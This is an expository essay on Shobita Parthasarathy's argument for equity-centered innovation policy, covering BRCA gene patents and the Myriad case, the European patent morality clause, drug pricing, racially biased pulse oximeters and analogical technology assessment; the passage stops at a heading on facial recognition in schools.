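# Shobita Parthasarathy's case for equity-centered science, technology and innovation policy

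## Gene testing, patents and the origins of the argument, 2007 to 2020

Shobita Parthasarathy argues that governments should judge innovation policy, the public rules and money that shape new technology, by whether it serves marginalized communities. These communities have little say in decisions about technology, which has often harmed or neglected them. In her view, governments have instead assumed that research funding, patents and markets will spread the benefits by themselves.

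Parthasarathy is a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, where she directs the Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program. Her field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines the history, social setting and politics of science and technology. According to the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy named president-elect of Society for Social Studies of Science* (2026), her term as president-elect of the field's international society starts in October 2026, and her term as president runs from 2027 to 2029. She took a biology degree at Chicago and a doctorate in STS at Cornell, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Shobita Parthasarathy named president-elect of global social studies of science body*. She developed her argument in work on breast cancer genes and patents on living things, and since 2020 she has extended it to innovation policy as a whole and, lately,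 to AI.

A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. In return, the holder publishes how the invention works. A patent does not give permission to sell the invention, so a company with a patent on a drug still needs a regulator's approval. If a government refuses a patent, everyone remains free to make the invention.

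The American system that Parthasarathy criticizes dates to 1945, when Vannevar Bush, who had run the country's wartime research, advised the president in *Science, the Endless Frontier* that government should pay for basic research and let scientists choose the topics. Bush expected better health, jobs and security to follow. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then let universities and small firms keep the patents on inventions from federally funded work and license them to companies, though the government retained a "march-in right" to require further licenses. The resulting system can be called market-driven innovation, because scientists set the priorities and private firms with patents bring the results to the public. In *Innovation as a Force for Equity*, Parthasarathy (2022) writes that this system rests on the assumption that "innovation, by its very nature, is socially beneficial", though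 she grants that it has succeeded by many measures.

Her own standard is equity, which she defines using a 2023 description from the US National Academies. In substance, it is the aim of finding and correcting social conditions that unfairly limit some people's freedom, opportunity or well-being. This differs from equal treatment, since a laboratory that charges every patient $3,000 treats them all alike even if some cannot pay. Equity is closer to distributive justice, the part of political philosophy concerned with how a society should divide benefits and burdens, but it also covers the conditions that produce the division. If poor women cannot afford a test, a subsidy would correct the distribution, but equity in this sense also requires examining why one company sets the price.

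The word "unfairly" leaves room in the definition for a defense of patents. A defender could say that high prices now fund cheap tests later, that the poor gain most in the end, and that the inequality in between is therefore fair. Assessing that argument requires evidence of how patents affect access, which is where Parthasarathy started.

### One gene test in two countries

Her first book, *Building Genetic Medicine* (2007), grew out of her doctoral research. In the Gender Security Project interview *Feminist Tech Geopolitics with Dr Shobita Parthasarathy*, she recalls that the Human Genome Project was ending while the country lacked good policies to make genetic tests benefit society. She chose to compare breast cancer testing in the United States and Britain.

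The tests look for mutations in two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The size of the increase was long unclear. *Rule 56.1 Statement of Material Facts* (2009), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed in a lawsuit, gives estimates for breast cancer that range from 3 to 86 percent. The range was so wide that nobody could tell from the biology alone who should take the test, so someone had to decide.

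In the United States the decision fell largely to Myriad Genetics, a University of Utah spin-off that held exclusive rights to patents on both genes. It had rivals at first. OncorMed sold a cheaper test, and a University of Pennsylvania laboratory screened for mutations with its own method. But the patents covered the genes themselves, so any way of reading them would infringe. According to the ACLU, Myriad sued the university in November 1998 and sent Yale's laboratory a cease-and-desist letter around December 2000, and both gave up their routine BRCA testing. From then on, any doctor could order Myriad's full sequencing of the two genes for any woman who could pay the price, which had passed $3,000 by 2009.

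Britain's National Health Service, which treats patients without charge, provided the test through its regional genetics clinics. Staff sorted women by family history into low, moderate and high risk, and offered the laboratory test, with counseling, only to the high-risk group. They usually searched for the mutation first in a relative who already had cancer. Parthasarathy argues that each country built its idea of the user into the technology, with the American test suited to a consumer with a right to information on demand and the British test to a patient with a claim to a fair share of a limited service.

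Both systems excluded some women. An American woman without good insurance could not buy the test, and a British woman with a moderate family history could not get it from the health service. The book is more convincing because it does not simply argue for the British approach.

Comparing the two countries shows that the gene sequence did not determine the form of the test, since the same discovery became a product in the United States and a rationed clinical service in Britain. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from patents, because Britain also had a public health service, regional clinics and different referral habits. In *The BRCA patent controversies*, van Zimmeren, Nicol and colleagues find that Myriad achieved a service monopoly only in the United States. On their account, the patents allowed Myriad to close the other laboratories but did not require it to,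 and the outcry against the company was largely a response to how it chose to use them. They cite Parthasarathy's book among their sources for the commercial decisions that researchers resented.

### The Myriad case

In 2009 the ACLU and the Public Patent Foundation sued Myriad, the University of Utah Research Foundation and the US patent office on behalf of medical associations, geneticists, counselors and patients. Their main argument, in the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2009), was that genes are products of nature, which US law does not allow anyone to patent. The patent office had held that a gene becomes patentable once a scientist has "isolated" it, or removed it from the cell. The lawyers also argued that the patents were unconstitutional because they restricted thought and speech, and because they impeded the scientific progress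 that the Constitution allows patents to promote.

Biographical notes on Parthasarathy often say that her first book influenced the 2013 Supreme Court case, as the Gender Security Project does, or the decision itself, as Ramesh does. The court papers show her role more exactly. She wrote an expert declaration for the plaintiffs, and the ACLU relied on it for at least fourteen of the numbered facts in its statement, citing nobody else for six of them. Those six include the price of OncorMed's test, the lawsuits between OncorMed and Myriad, and the public money behind the discovery. The National Institutes of Health paid a third of the cost of finding BRCA1, with about $2 million in grants to the University of Utah. This is the pattern associated with the Bayh-Dole Act, in which one firm controls a publicly funded discovery. The six also include her point that a single laboratory ends up dictating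 the standard of patient care for a disease, and a passage, more argument than fact, in which the ACLU invites the court to imagine that Watson and Crick had patented the double helix.

Parthasarathy's testimony was a history of the test and its market. The case was decided on whether isolated DNA differs from DNA in the body, and on that question the lawyers cited geneticists and pathologists. In *Association For Molecular Pathology v. United States Patent and Trademark Office*, the district judge, Sweet (2010), declared the disputed claims invalid under section 101 of the patent statute, which defines what kinds of thing a person may patent, and left the constitutional claims undecided. The University of Michigan's *U-M professor*, an advisory to journalists before the Supreme Court hearing, describes her declaration as "heavily cited by the district court". A judge can cite a witness for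 background and still base the ruling on something else. It seems fair to credit her with a real part in the plaintiffs' factual record, but nothing in these documents shows that she influenced the Supreme Court's reasoning.

On June 13, 2013, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that isolated genes are products of nature and cannot be patented, according to the ACLU's *BRCA FAQs*. cDNA, a laboratory copy without the non-coding stretches, remains patentable. In the University of Michigan's *U-Michigan experts available to discuss Supreme Court ruling on human gene patents*, Parthasarathy called the decision narrow and expected gene patents to continue harming research and access to care.

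She was too pessimistic about BRCA testing. Within days of the ruling, Ambry Genetics announced a cheaper test, and other firms followed. Myriad, which had by then earned more than $2 billion from its tests, sued Ambry over patent claims the Court had not considered, so laboratories still had to contend with gene patents, as she had predicted. But a federal judge refused to halt Ambry's sales in March 2014, and an appeals court upheld the refusal that December. Because the health system stayed the same, the speed of the change is better evidence than the two-country comparison that the patents themselves had kept competitors out and prices up.

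Whether the patents did enough good to justify that harm is a separate dispute. Myriad's president, Gregory Critchfield, maintained in his answer to the plaintiffs (*Declaration of Dr. Gregory C. Critchfield*) that they had promoted research. The law professor Chris Holman goes further in a policy brief from CPIP, an intellectual property center at George Mason University. He argues that patents attract the capital that brings a test to market and give a company reason to educate doctors and win over insurers. The competitors that rushed in during 2013 entered a market that Myriad had spent years building, so their arrival does not refute him. On the other side, Pennsylvania, Yale and OncorMed had all offered testing before Myriad stopped them, and the ACLU cites a survey in which 53 percent of US laboratory directors had decided against developing a test because of a gene patent or license.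 That figure comes from a litigant and does not account for tests that patents may have helped create. ELSIhub's *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (2025), a reading guide for which Parthasarathy suggested literature, treats the "good or bad" framing of gene patents as an obstacle to policies that would serve both innovation and fair access.

### A mouse before two patent offices

The Myriad plaintiffs won in court by arguing that genes are products of nature. In her second book, *Patent Politics* (2017), Parthasarathy asks why they had no way to tell the US patent office that a patent would hurt patients. She compares fights over patents on animals, embryonic stem cells, genes and plants in the United States and Europe. She had already summarized her thesis in *Fulfilling the public good* (2016), writing that patent systems influence the ethical, social and economic consequences of new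 technology and that hardly anyone pays attention to them.

A clear example of the contrast dates from the 1980s, when Harvard scientists gave mice a gene that made them prone to cancer and therefore useful for cancer research. The university applied for patents in both the United States and Europe.

American examiners asked whether the animal was new, useful, non-obvious and made by humans. The Supreme Court had set the precedent in 1980, when it allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium and told those who feared the consequences to take their case to Congress. Harvard got its patent in April 1988. Animal welfare groups and farmers sued over the patent office's policy of allowing patents on animals. An appeals court dismissed their suit in 1991 because they lacked standing, the direct legal stake a plaintiff needs, and no court or examiner ever addressed the substance of their objections.

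The European Patent Office works under a treaty that bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend morality or "ordre public", roughly the basic order of society. Anyone may file an objection within nine months of a grant, without showing a personal stake, and a panel of the office must rule on it. The European examiners at first took a position close to the American one, that patent law was the wrong instrument for the moral question, and they refused to patent the mouse in 1989 on another ground. The office's appeal board sent the case back in 1990 with instructions to weigh the animals' suffering and the risk to the environment against the benefit to humanity. The examiners did so and granted the patent in 1992. Seventeen opponents then filed objections, and the office narrowed the patent from all non-human mammals to rodents in 2001 and to mice in 2004.

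Parthasarathy attributes the difference to political culture and history. Americans came to see the patent office as a technical and legal body that rewards inventors, so they regarded inventors, examiners, patent lawyers and competitors as the people with relevant knowledge. In Europe, environmental groups, Green politicians and others kept arguing that a patent is a public act with a moral side. European law came to reflect this view, and a 1998 European Union directive rules out patents on human cloning and on changes to the human germ line, the genes that pass to descendants. The American position was not inevitable, since nineteenth-century US courts refused to uphold patents on inventions they thought harmful to good morals, but later courts let the doctrine lapse.

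The European procedure achieved less than this may suggest. The mouse patent expired in 2005, a year after the last ruling, so the opponents spent most of its life arguing over its scope. Animal suffering had counted as a moral objection, but when opponents of a BRCA1 patent complained that it would raise the cost of testing and damage patient care, an appeal board replied in 2007 that the morality clause covers the use of an invention, not the economic effects of owning it. This result is awkward for an argument about equity, because reduced access was the most important harm in the Myriad case, and the more open of the two systems excluded it.

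### Patents as a way to regulate

In October 2018 Parthasarathy turned the analysis into a proposal, in a *Nature* article on CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing technique that lets scientists alter DNA cheaply and precisely. According to the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy calls for patent regulation in rapidly-advancing gene editing* (2018), she argued that existing biotechnology laws are out of date and new ones could take years, while patents on CRISPR already limit who may use it and for what. Some of the research institutions that own these patents had begun to write ethical conditions into their licenses. She wanted governments to take over that role, with "more-formal, comprehensive, government-driven regulation using the patent system". An advisory committee would guide the government on when to exert control over a gene-editing patent. US law offers a precedent, since it has long barred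 patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons.

A month later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Her warning about slow laws looked prescient. But the case also exposes a weakness in the remedy, since he had disregarded ethical and legal guidelines that already applied to him, and a patent rule mostly influences people who hope to sell something. Europe had by then refused patents on germ-line editing for twenty years, which removes a commercial reward but does not prohibit the editing itself.

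Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx, in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, judge her plan faster than ordinary legislation, and more stable and democratically legitimate than the private licenses, whose rules a patent holder writes alone and can drop at will. They worry that it would end up as a "half-way house", because one government's committee may lack the legitimacy to settle a worldwide question and still be slower than a private licensor. They also ask whether any patent-based scheme would reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act. They suggest keeping her basic idea but giving the role to an ethics committee at the World Trade Organization. Other scholars have also looked to patent law, as the University of Illinois' *Use patent law to curb unethical human-genome editing* shows for edits that children would inherit.

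The broadest objection is that patent offices have neither the competence nor the mandate to make social judgments. Examiners know chemistry, engineering and patent law. They are not elected, and other agencies already decide whether a product is safe or a practice lawful. A US appeals court made the point about mandate in a 1999 case about a drink dispenser designed to mislead customers. It said Congress had not meant patent law to replace the government's ordinary powers to protect the public.

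Parthasarathy first argues from the history that a patent office granting a gene patent has already affected who gets tested and at what price, even if nobody there sees the grant as a social judgment. Ignoring those effects therefore does not make the office neutral. On competence, her advisory committee would supply knowledge that examiners lack. On mandate, the European treaty shows that legislators can give a patent office this task, and she concedes that patent law would be "just one of many regulatory schemes". Her reply is strong against the claim that patent decisions are purely technical, but weaker on whether the patent office is the right place to intervene. A decision's social effects do not determine who should manage them, and a price rule or a public testing service might have helped the women in the Myriad case more directly than changing what examiners consider.

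Her other *Nature* piece on patents from these years, *Racism is baked into patent systems* (Parthasarathy, 2020), reviews a book by Anjali Vats. Its central claim, that intellectual property law imagines the creator as white, is Vats's. *Patently unequal*, from Arts Law, an Australian legal center for artists, explains that in Vats's view the law separates Western "science" from non-Western "traditional knowledge" and reserves the idea of invention for science. A US patent granted in 1995 on the use of turmeric to heal wounds, a household remedy in India, fits this description. American law at the time counted foreign knowledge against a patent only if someone had published or patented it, so India's research council had to produce printed texts before the patent office revoked the patent in 1997.

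Such cases convinced Parthasarathy that apparently technical rules, such as the printed-publication rule and the treatment of "isolated" genes, embed values about whose knowledge counts and who may own a gene. She also concluded that the choice of experts determines which harms people notice. Two of the Myriad plaintiffs, Lisbeth Ceriani and Patrice Fortune, had public insurance for people on low incomes, from Massachusetts and California respectively. Myriad would not accept it, and neither woman could pay for the test herself. Geneticists in the same case testified that minority patients disproportionately received results of "uncertain significance", meaning that a patient's gene is unusual but it is unclear whether she should worry. Patent examiners had no reason to ask about either problem. Both entered the record because patients, counselors and outside scientists were able to bring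 them before a court.

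## The general case for equity in innovation policy, from 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted Parthasarathy to extend her criticism from patents to innovation policy as a whole. In a 2020 paper, whose abstract appears on The Living Library, she argued that the American approach had hurt poor and marginalized communities and that "the benefits of innovation do not simply trickle down". She then wrote a paper for the Next System Project, summarized in the Ford School's *Parthasarathy calls for people-centric health innovation* (2021). She made her case most fully in the 2022 essay *Innovation as a Force for Equity* and restated it for general readers in Boston Review's *Can innovation serve the public good* in July 2023.

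The essay opens with the gap in life expectancy between the wealthiest and poorest 1 percent of Americans, which is 14.6 years for men and 10.1 years for women. Yet taxpayers fund much of the country's medical research, and Parthasarathy cites a review crediting public money with a direct role in discovering 153 drugs and vaccines between 1970 and 2009. Smoking, work and housing also affect how long people live, so the gap indicates the size of the problem but not how much of it innovation policy causes. She links the two by describing four failures: unaffordable products, research that neglects living conditions, a narrow set of funded researchers, and biased devices that nobody corrects.

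### Prices, priorities and grants

Her main example of an unaffordable product is treatment for hepatitis C, which affects about 3.5 million Americans, according to the essay. A twelve-week course of effective new drugs costs $84,000 to $95,000. Parthasarathy blames patents, and notes that companies file new ones on parts of the same drug. They sought an average of 38 years of patent protection for the country's twelve top-selling drugs.

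Those hepatitis C prices date from 2013 and 2014. A competing patented drug arrived in 2017 at $26,400 for eight weeks of treatment, and in 2019 Gilead, which had set the original prices, began selling generic versions of its own drugs for $24,000. Competition between patent holders had therefore cut list prices by more than two-thirds before the essay came out. Even so, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2023 that only about a third of Americans diagnosed with hepatitis C had been cured, so price was clearly not the only barrier.

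Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, is a better test of her view that the government gives away its bargaining power. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Defense. A Japanese company sells it for more than $129,000 per patient per year in the United States, far above its price in other rich countries. Campaigners asked the government to use its march-in right so that other manufacturers could make the drug. An agency may use the right if health needs remain unmet, or if the patent holder has not made the invention available "on reasonable terms". The main legal dispute is whether a very high price breaches that condition. The Defense Department refused the request because it considered the drug widely available despite its price. When Parthasarathy wrote, no agency had used the right.

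Her second complaint is that researchers focus on biology more than living conditions. Asthma has no cure, but air pollution, fumes and dust can trigger it, and it is rising fastest in disadvantaged communities of color. Research has nevertheless concentrated on genes and biological mechanisms. In *Maximizing the Good of Innovation*, a podcast from Issues in Science and Technology, she explains that two sets of incentives reinforce each other: scientists look for findings that hold everywhere, and companies look for products they can sell everywhere. Both incentives favor developing inhalers. Cleaner air would help everyone in a neighborhood, including people who could never afford the drug, but no company can patent it. The argument is plausible, though the essay doesn't break down asthma spending to show how uneven the research is. People with asthma would also still need inhalers if the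 air were cleaner.

The evidence on who receives grants is firmer. According to the essay, Harvard gets more federal research money than all historically Black colleges and universities combined, and NIH is less likely to award its main research grant, the R01, to Black scientists than to white scientists with similar records. Travis Hoppe and colleagues at NIH reported in 2019 that 10.7 percent of applications from Black scientists succeeded, compared with 17.7 percent from white scientists. Topic choice explained over a fifth of the gap. Black applicants more often proposed work on communities and populations, while proposals with words such as "cartilage" and "neuron" did better. A later NIH analysis traced the topic effect largely to differences in the share of applications that each NIH institute can fund. That puts some of the blame on the people who divide the budget rather than on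 reviewers, so it supports Parthasarathy's demand for a public say in priorities more than her demand for seats on review panels.

### The pulse oximeter

Parthasarathy uses the pulse oximeter to show how a biased device can stay in use. The device clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it. The proportion of each that blood absorbs depends on how much oxygen it carries, so the device compares the two and converts the result into an oxygen percentage. Makers calibrate this conversion on volunteers whose oxygen levels they know from blood samples. Melanin also absorbs light, and according to Stanford's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap*, makers have typically calibrated the devices on mostly light-skinned people. Readings can be too high for people with darker skin.

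In 2020 the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas drew attention to the problem, and physicians at the University of Michigan then measured it. They looked for patients whose oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen level of 92 to 96 percent while a blood test showed less than 88 percent. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports that they found this in 11.7 percent of Black patients and 3.6 percent of white patients. The 2022 essay noted that nobody had studied other communities of color. Later research found similar errors in those communities. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* reports low oxygen that oximeters missed in an estimated 6.6 percent of both Asian and American Indian hospital patients, compared with 3.6 percent of white patients. Most of these studies pool devices from different makers, as *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points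 out, so their results don't show which model a hospital should avoid.

The errors affect treatment. In a study of COVID-19 patients at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital system, researchers linked the overestimate in Black patients to a 4.5-hour delay in starting oxygen, MedTech Dive reports. A Mass General Brigham study suggests that the problem extends to sleep medicine. Oximeter-based scoring picked up about 20 percent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

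In *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results*, Alsan, Einav and colleagues (2026) examined 3.5 million emergency visits to veterans' hospitals and compared Black and white patients with the same oximeter reading. Because the device overestimates oxygen in darker-skinned patients, the Black patients were probably sicker and should have received more follow-up care. They received less, including less supplemental oxygen. The device alone cannot explain the difference, because clinicians saw the same reading for both groups. An accurate oximeter would therefore remove only one source of harm.

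Parthasarathy has given two accounts of the oximeter's history. In the 2022 essay, Hewlett-Packard tested its 1970s oximeter on people of color and let users calibrate it to the individual. A small company then patented a new version, did not test it on a range of patients, and used its patent rights to keep out competitors and refuse requests for accuracy data. The bias became clear only during the pandemic. In the 2023 version, a Japanese engineer, Takuo Aoyagi, discovered the principle and American companies developed it. Physicians published doubts about the device's accuracy in the 1990s and 2000s, but the companies mostly ignored them.

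The second version fits the record better. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* dates the first reports of differences between oximeters and blood tests to soon after the device's invention in the 1980s. The record also weakens the case against patents, because the bias persisted even though rival makers were selling oximeters well before the early 2000s, by which time patents from the early 1980s had expired. In a passage that UMBC quotes, Moran-Thomas reports that engineers would no longer share their calibration data when the physician Meir Kryger asked for it. That data was a trade secret, though, so granting fewer patents would not have released it. The more basic problem was that no one had to act on the warnings doctors had published.

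The essay goes too far in saying that racial bias lies outside the remit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In 2013 the agency advised makers to include at least two dark-skinned people, or 15 percent of the total, in their tests. It issued a public warning in 2021, held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and published draft guidance on better testing in January 2025, according to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*. The agency had the authority but used it gently and slowly. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists the final version among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027. Some researchers also worry that the draft could cause unintended harm unless it is refined, as Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports. Medtronic has won FDA clearance for a processor that it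 says gives more consistent readings across skin tones.

### How the reforms would work

Parthasarathy wants more people to ask these questions, and to ask them long before a device reaches a regulator. Members of affected communities would help set priorities at agencies such as NIH and have some authority in grant review. Her precedent is the breast cancer movement of the 1990s, whose activists argued that having the disease gave them knowledge that scientists lacked. They won seats on review panels, where patients still serve, and persuaded Congress to pay for research into environmental causes. At the patent office, she would broaden the membership of the public advisory committee, whose members in 2022 all came from patent law and the technology industry. She would also let citizens tell examiners how a broadly written patent might affect health.

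Residents went further in Flint, Michigan, where the water supply poisoned people with lead after officials switched its source in 2014. Researchers rushed in, and residents who distrusted them set up the Healthy Flint Research Coordinating Center with Michigan universities. According to the 2022 essay, the center must approve all research in the city, and it often asks for changes. In an example from Boston Review, residents were worried about asthma, so researchers mapped asthma rates against past pollution from car factories. The results informed a response that included mobile health units. Parthasarathy says the national system neglects this kind of asthma research.

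Her most distinctive proposal is the equity impact assessment, a required study of whom a technology would benefit and whom it would harm. Applicants for federal grants would have to explain whether their design is fair, whether it will reach people fairly, whether they consulted those affected, and how similar technologies had worked out. Agencies would need reviewers and staff able to judge the answers.

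A condition on federal grants would have missed the oximeter, which private companies brought to market. The 2023 essay partly closes this gap by proposing a second assessment when a patent application becomes public. Panels of experts and citizens, modeled on the boards that review the ethics of research on human subjects, would ask whether the design could work worse for some groups. Someone reading an oximeter patent might well have asked about skin color. But doctors raised that question in medical journals with little effect, so an assessment would need the power to require tests or delay approval. Parthasarathy imagines a milder assessment that prompts further studies and an early caution to users. She accepts in the podcast that her approach might make innovation "a little slower".

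Other reforms would change what the government pays for. Agencies would spend much more on research that combines medicine and engineering with social science. Her example is a phone app for preventing heart disease and stroke. Interviews with Black people showed that they were wary of medical institutions and that many urban areas lacked safe places to exercise, so the app alone would not have solved the problem. New offices would look for useful inventions by people without formal training, such as nurses and maintenance workers, and support work that no company would sell, such as pollution cleanup. For products that reach the market, she suggests several ways to avoid monopoly. A nonexclusive license lets several manufacturers compete on price. A prize pays the inventor a lump sum from public funds in return for giving up any patent. The government could also suspend patents, use its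 march-in right, or develop some products itself.

### Health care, patents and incentives

One objection is that high prices and poor access are failures of health care, not innovation policy. Parthasarathy replies that this division is itself a political choice, and that NIH accepted some responsibility when it created a program to bring COVID-19 tests to underserved communities. The NIH example is weak evidence, since an agency can help with a problem it did not cause. The Xtandi example seems to support the objection. Other rich countries also grant drug patents but pay far less, largely because their governments bargain over prices. Medicare has also bargained over Xtandi, and in November 2025 it announced a price of about half the list price, starting in 2027. Her argument is stronger for choices that no insurer can reverse later, such as which diseases to study or whom to test a device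 on.

Her critics' strongest argument concerns incentives. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. This suggests that the benefits do spread, but an average across all consumers doesn't show how much reached the poor. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found, also in 2004, that drug companies develop more drugs where the potential market grows. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) found that companies run fewer trials of cancer treatments that take longer to test, partly because these drugs have less patent life left when they go on sale. Weakening patents without putting another incentive in their place would probably mean fewer new drugs.

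Some of this work also supports Parthasarathy's case. If companies follow the size of the market, they will neglect people who cannot pay, and Budish and his colleagues found that the neglected research includes prevention. Patents also differ in how much they matter. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019) found that gene patents had on average no measurable effect on later research, so the harm in the Myriad case lay more in the price and availability of the test. Prizes are her best answer because they keep a reward for invention, but she does not say how large they should be or who would set them. A prize for a major drug would have to be worth billions of dollars.

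I-MAK, a group that campaigns for patent reform, supports her in *Innovating for Equity*, where Issues in Science and Technology printed two replies to the essay. One of I-MAK's founders reports that companies file an average of 131 patents on each of ten top drugs. The group estimates that eight extra years of protection for the cancer drug Keytruda will cost Americans $137 billion. Limiting the patents filed after a drug's first one looks safer than weakening patents in general, since the first patent would still reward the original discovery.

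### Whose knowledge counts

Parthasarathy holds that all people are experts in their own needs, lives and circumstances. In *Virtual diversity revisited*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) accept that people without scientific training can have expertise from experience. But they want scientists to learn enough about a community to represent its knowledge in scientific debate, an approach they call "virtual diversity".

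One of their disagreements is about Flint. Marc Edwards, an outside specialist in lead, showed that the river water was leaching lead from the pipes, and the city switched its supply back. Parthasarathy argues that his focus on lead made him miss other problems, including an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease. Collins and his colleagues reply that Edwards solved one problem and that a better-prepared expert could have handled the rest. They also cite the British parents in the 1990s who were convinced that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism. The parents knew their children well, but only population studies could test their claim, which was false.

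Community expertise is therefore most reliable on what people need and how a technology fits into their lives. Somebody still has to test residents' claims about causes, as scientists did in Flint. Parthasarathy's proposals do not clearly separate these two kinds of claims, and a community panel with authority over grants would have to judge both.

### Sanitary pads, laptops and scale

Parthasarathy's model for a community innovation office is India's National Innovation Foundation, which the government set up in 2000. It sends scouts to poor areas each year to find inventions by people who are "knowledge rich" but "resource poor", and supports them with awards, grants and loans.

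In her research on India, Parthasarathy is much less enthusiastic about "inclusive innovation", the idea that technology designed for and by the poor will lift them out of poverty. *A Tale of Two Perspectives on Innovation and Global Equity* (Parthasarathy, 2023) examines the case of Arunachalam Muruganantham, who invented a machine for making cheap sanitary pads. Women's groups bought the machines to start small businesses, and he became internationally famous. The Ford School's *A tale of two perspectives on innovation and global equity* (2024) summarizes her criticism that the pads were of lower quality than commercial ones, the machines often broke down, and many villages had no way to dispose of the waste. She had already argued in Discard Studies' *The power (& disempowerment) of Menstrual Hygiene Management* (2019) that researchers had debunked the figures on Indian girls missing school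 because of menstruation. In her view, a cheap product made a doubtful problem look urgent, and the attention to its inventor obscured the methods Indian women had developed over centuries.

This is hard to reconcile with her praise for the foundation. It looks for inventors like Muruganantham, who had little formal education and devised a low-cost solution, and Causeartist reports that it gave him an award. In *Boston Review*, only months before the critical paper appeared, she also praised another Indian project for low-cost disposable pads, which a government research council designed with a women's organization. She could answer that those pads reflected what women said they wanted, but disposable pads create waste whoever designs them. Her two positions are consistent only if what matters is who defines the problem, and rewarding poor inventors does not ensure that the people affected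 define it.

Local solutions are also often criticized for helping a few people and never spreading. Parthasarathy addressed this criticism in September 2025 in her first column for *Science*. According to the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy’s “Expert Voices” column in Science* (2025), she argued that the drive to scale can itself deepen inequality, because a standard product is built on assumptions about its users that are wrong in some places. Her examples were the oximeter, the sanitary pads and One Laptop per Child, a project to give cheap computers to poor schoolchildren. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, had predicted shipments of up to 150 million a year by the end of 2007, but only a few hundred thousand laptops had shipped by June 2009. Most randomized trials found that the laptops did not improve test scores or attendance, according to an interview in MIT Technology Review.

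The laptops are good evidence that giving more children a poor solution does not help them. They are weaker evidence against scale itself, since vaccines are also standard products and have saved millions of poor children. A corrected oximeter would have to reach hospitals everywhere to do much good. Parthasarathy asks for "curiosity and skepticism" about scale, not its rejection, and she has said that her own field should pay more attention to practices that can spread across countries.

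### From Washington to the universities

The sociologist Daniel Kleinman wrote the other reply to the 2022 essay. He agreed with her aims but doubted that they would last. He wrote that the European Union, foundations and universities had all tried similar reforms, but few had moved beyond the pilot stage. In his view, the American system had served narrow interests from the start, because Vannevar Bush's plan had prevailed over Senator Harley Kilgore's rival proposal to fund research according to social need. Only sustained pressure on the federal government would change it. Kleinman saw some hope in the Biden White House, which had created a science and society division in its science office.

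Events since then have mostly supported his caution. NIH rejected another request to march in on Xtandi in March 2023. That December the Biden administration proposed guidelines that would have let agencies consider price, but it left office without finalizing them. Parthasarathy wanted march-in rights used to help patients, but in August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened to use them against Harvard as part of the Trump administration's wider conflict with the university.

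She had also hoped that ARPA-H, a new agency for ambitious health research, would be the first to adopt her reforms. Congress created it in 2022 with $1 billion, far less than the $6.5 billion President Biden had proposed. Its program managers were given wide freedom to choose projects, which is quite different from community control. The closest federal equivalent to her grant condition was a Department of Energy rule requiring applicants to submit a plan for inclusive and equitable research. The rule concerned research teams more than the effects of their inventions, and the department dropped it in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked Biden's order on racial equity.

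By January 2026 Parthasarathy was writing about cuts to research funding and new political conditions on grants. In her second *Science* column, *Repairing trust in science requires a more inclusive understanding of innovation* (Parthasarathy, 2026), she argues that the crisis is one of public trust, which scientists have misread as a failure of communication. She now directs her advice at universities. Scientists should work with local people on their inventions and credit them, and should press their commercialization offices to choose licensees who will keep prices low and maintain old devices, according to the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science* (2026). Universities can do this without federal action, though a license condition protects patients only if the university enforces it.

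Parthasarathy's foreign examples support different parts of her argument. India's official recognition of grassroots inventors fits her call for humility toward communities. She credits South Korea with launching COVID-19 tests quickly and keeping deaths low. The country had linked research, patient care and disease surveillance after an earlier epidemic. A capable central government did that work, so the example supports public coordination more than community control.

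## Forecasting the effects of facial recognition and language models, 2020 to 2022

Parthasarathy's equity impact assessment would ask applicants how technologies similar to theirs had worked out. Since 2020, the Technology Assessment Project, a group at her University of Michigan program, has tried to answer that question for technologies that are only starting to spread. The group forecasts a new technology's effects from the history of similar older ones, a method called the analogical case study. Its first report covered facial recognition in schools, and a 2022 report covered large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can process and produce language.

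The method addresses a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. The Michigan teams try to anticipate the harm by studying past technologies. They rely on a finding from STS that societies tend to develop and adopt technologies in recurring patterns.

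A team starts by listing older technologies that either do a similar job to the new one or raised problems that people already expect from it. The team defines "technology" broadly enough to count police officers stationed in schools as a surveillance technology. The researchers then read the history of each case to learn who gained, who lost, who objected and how governments responded. This reading suggests further cases, which they add until new cases stop revealing new effects. Finally, they compare the cases, infer what the new technology will probably do, and recommend policies. Because the histories show which groups were hurt before, the team can ask about marginalized communities before anyone has bought the product.

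### Facial recognition in schools

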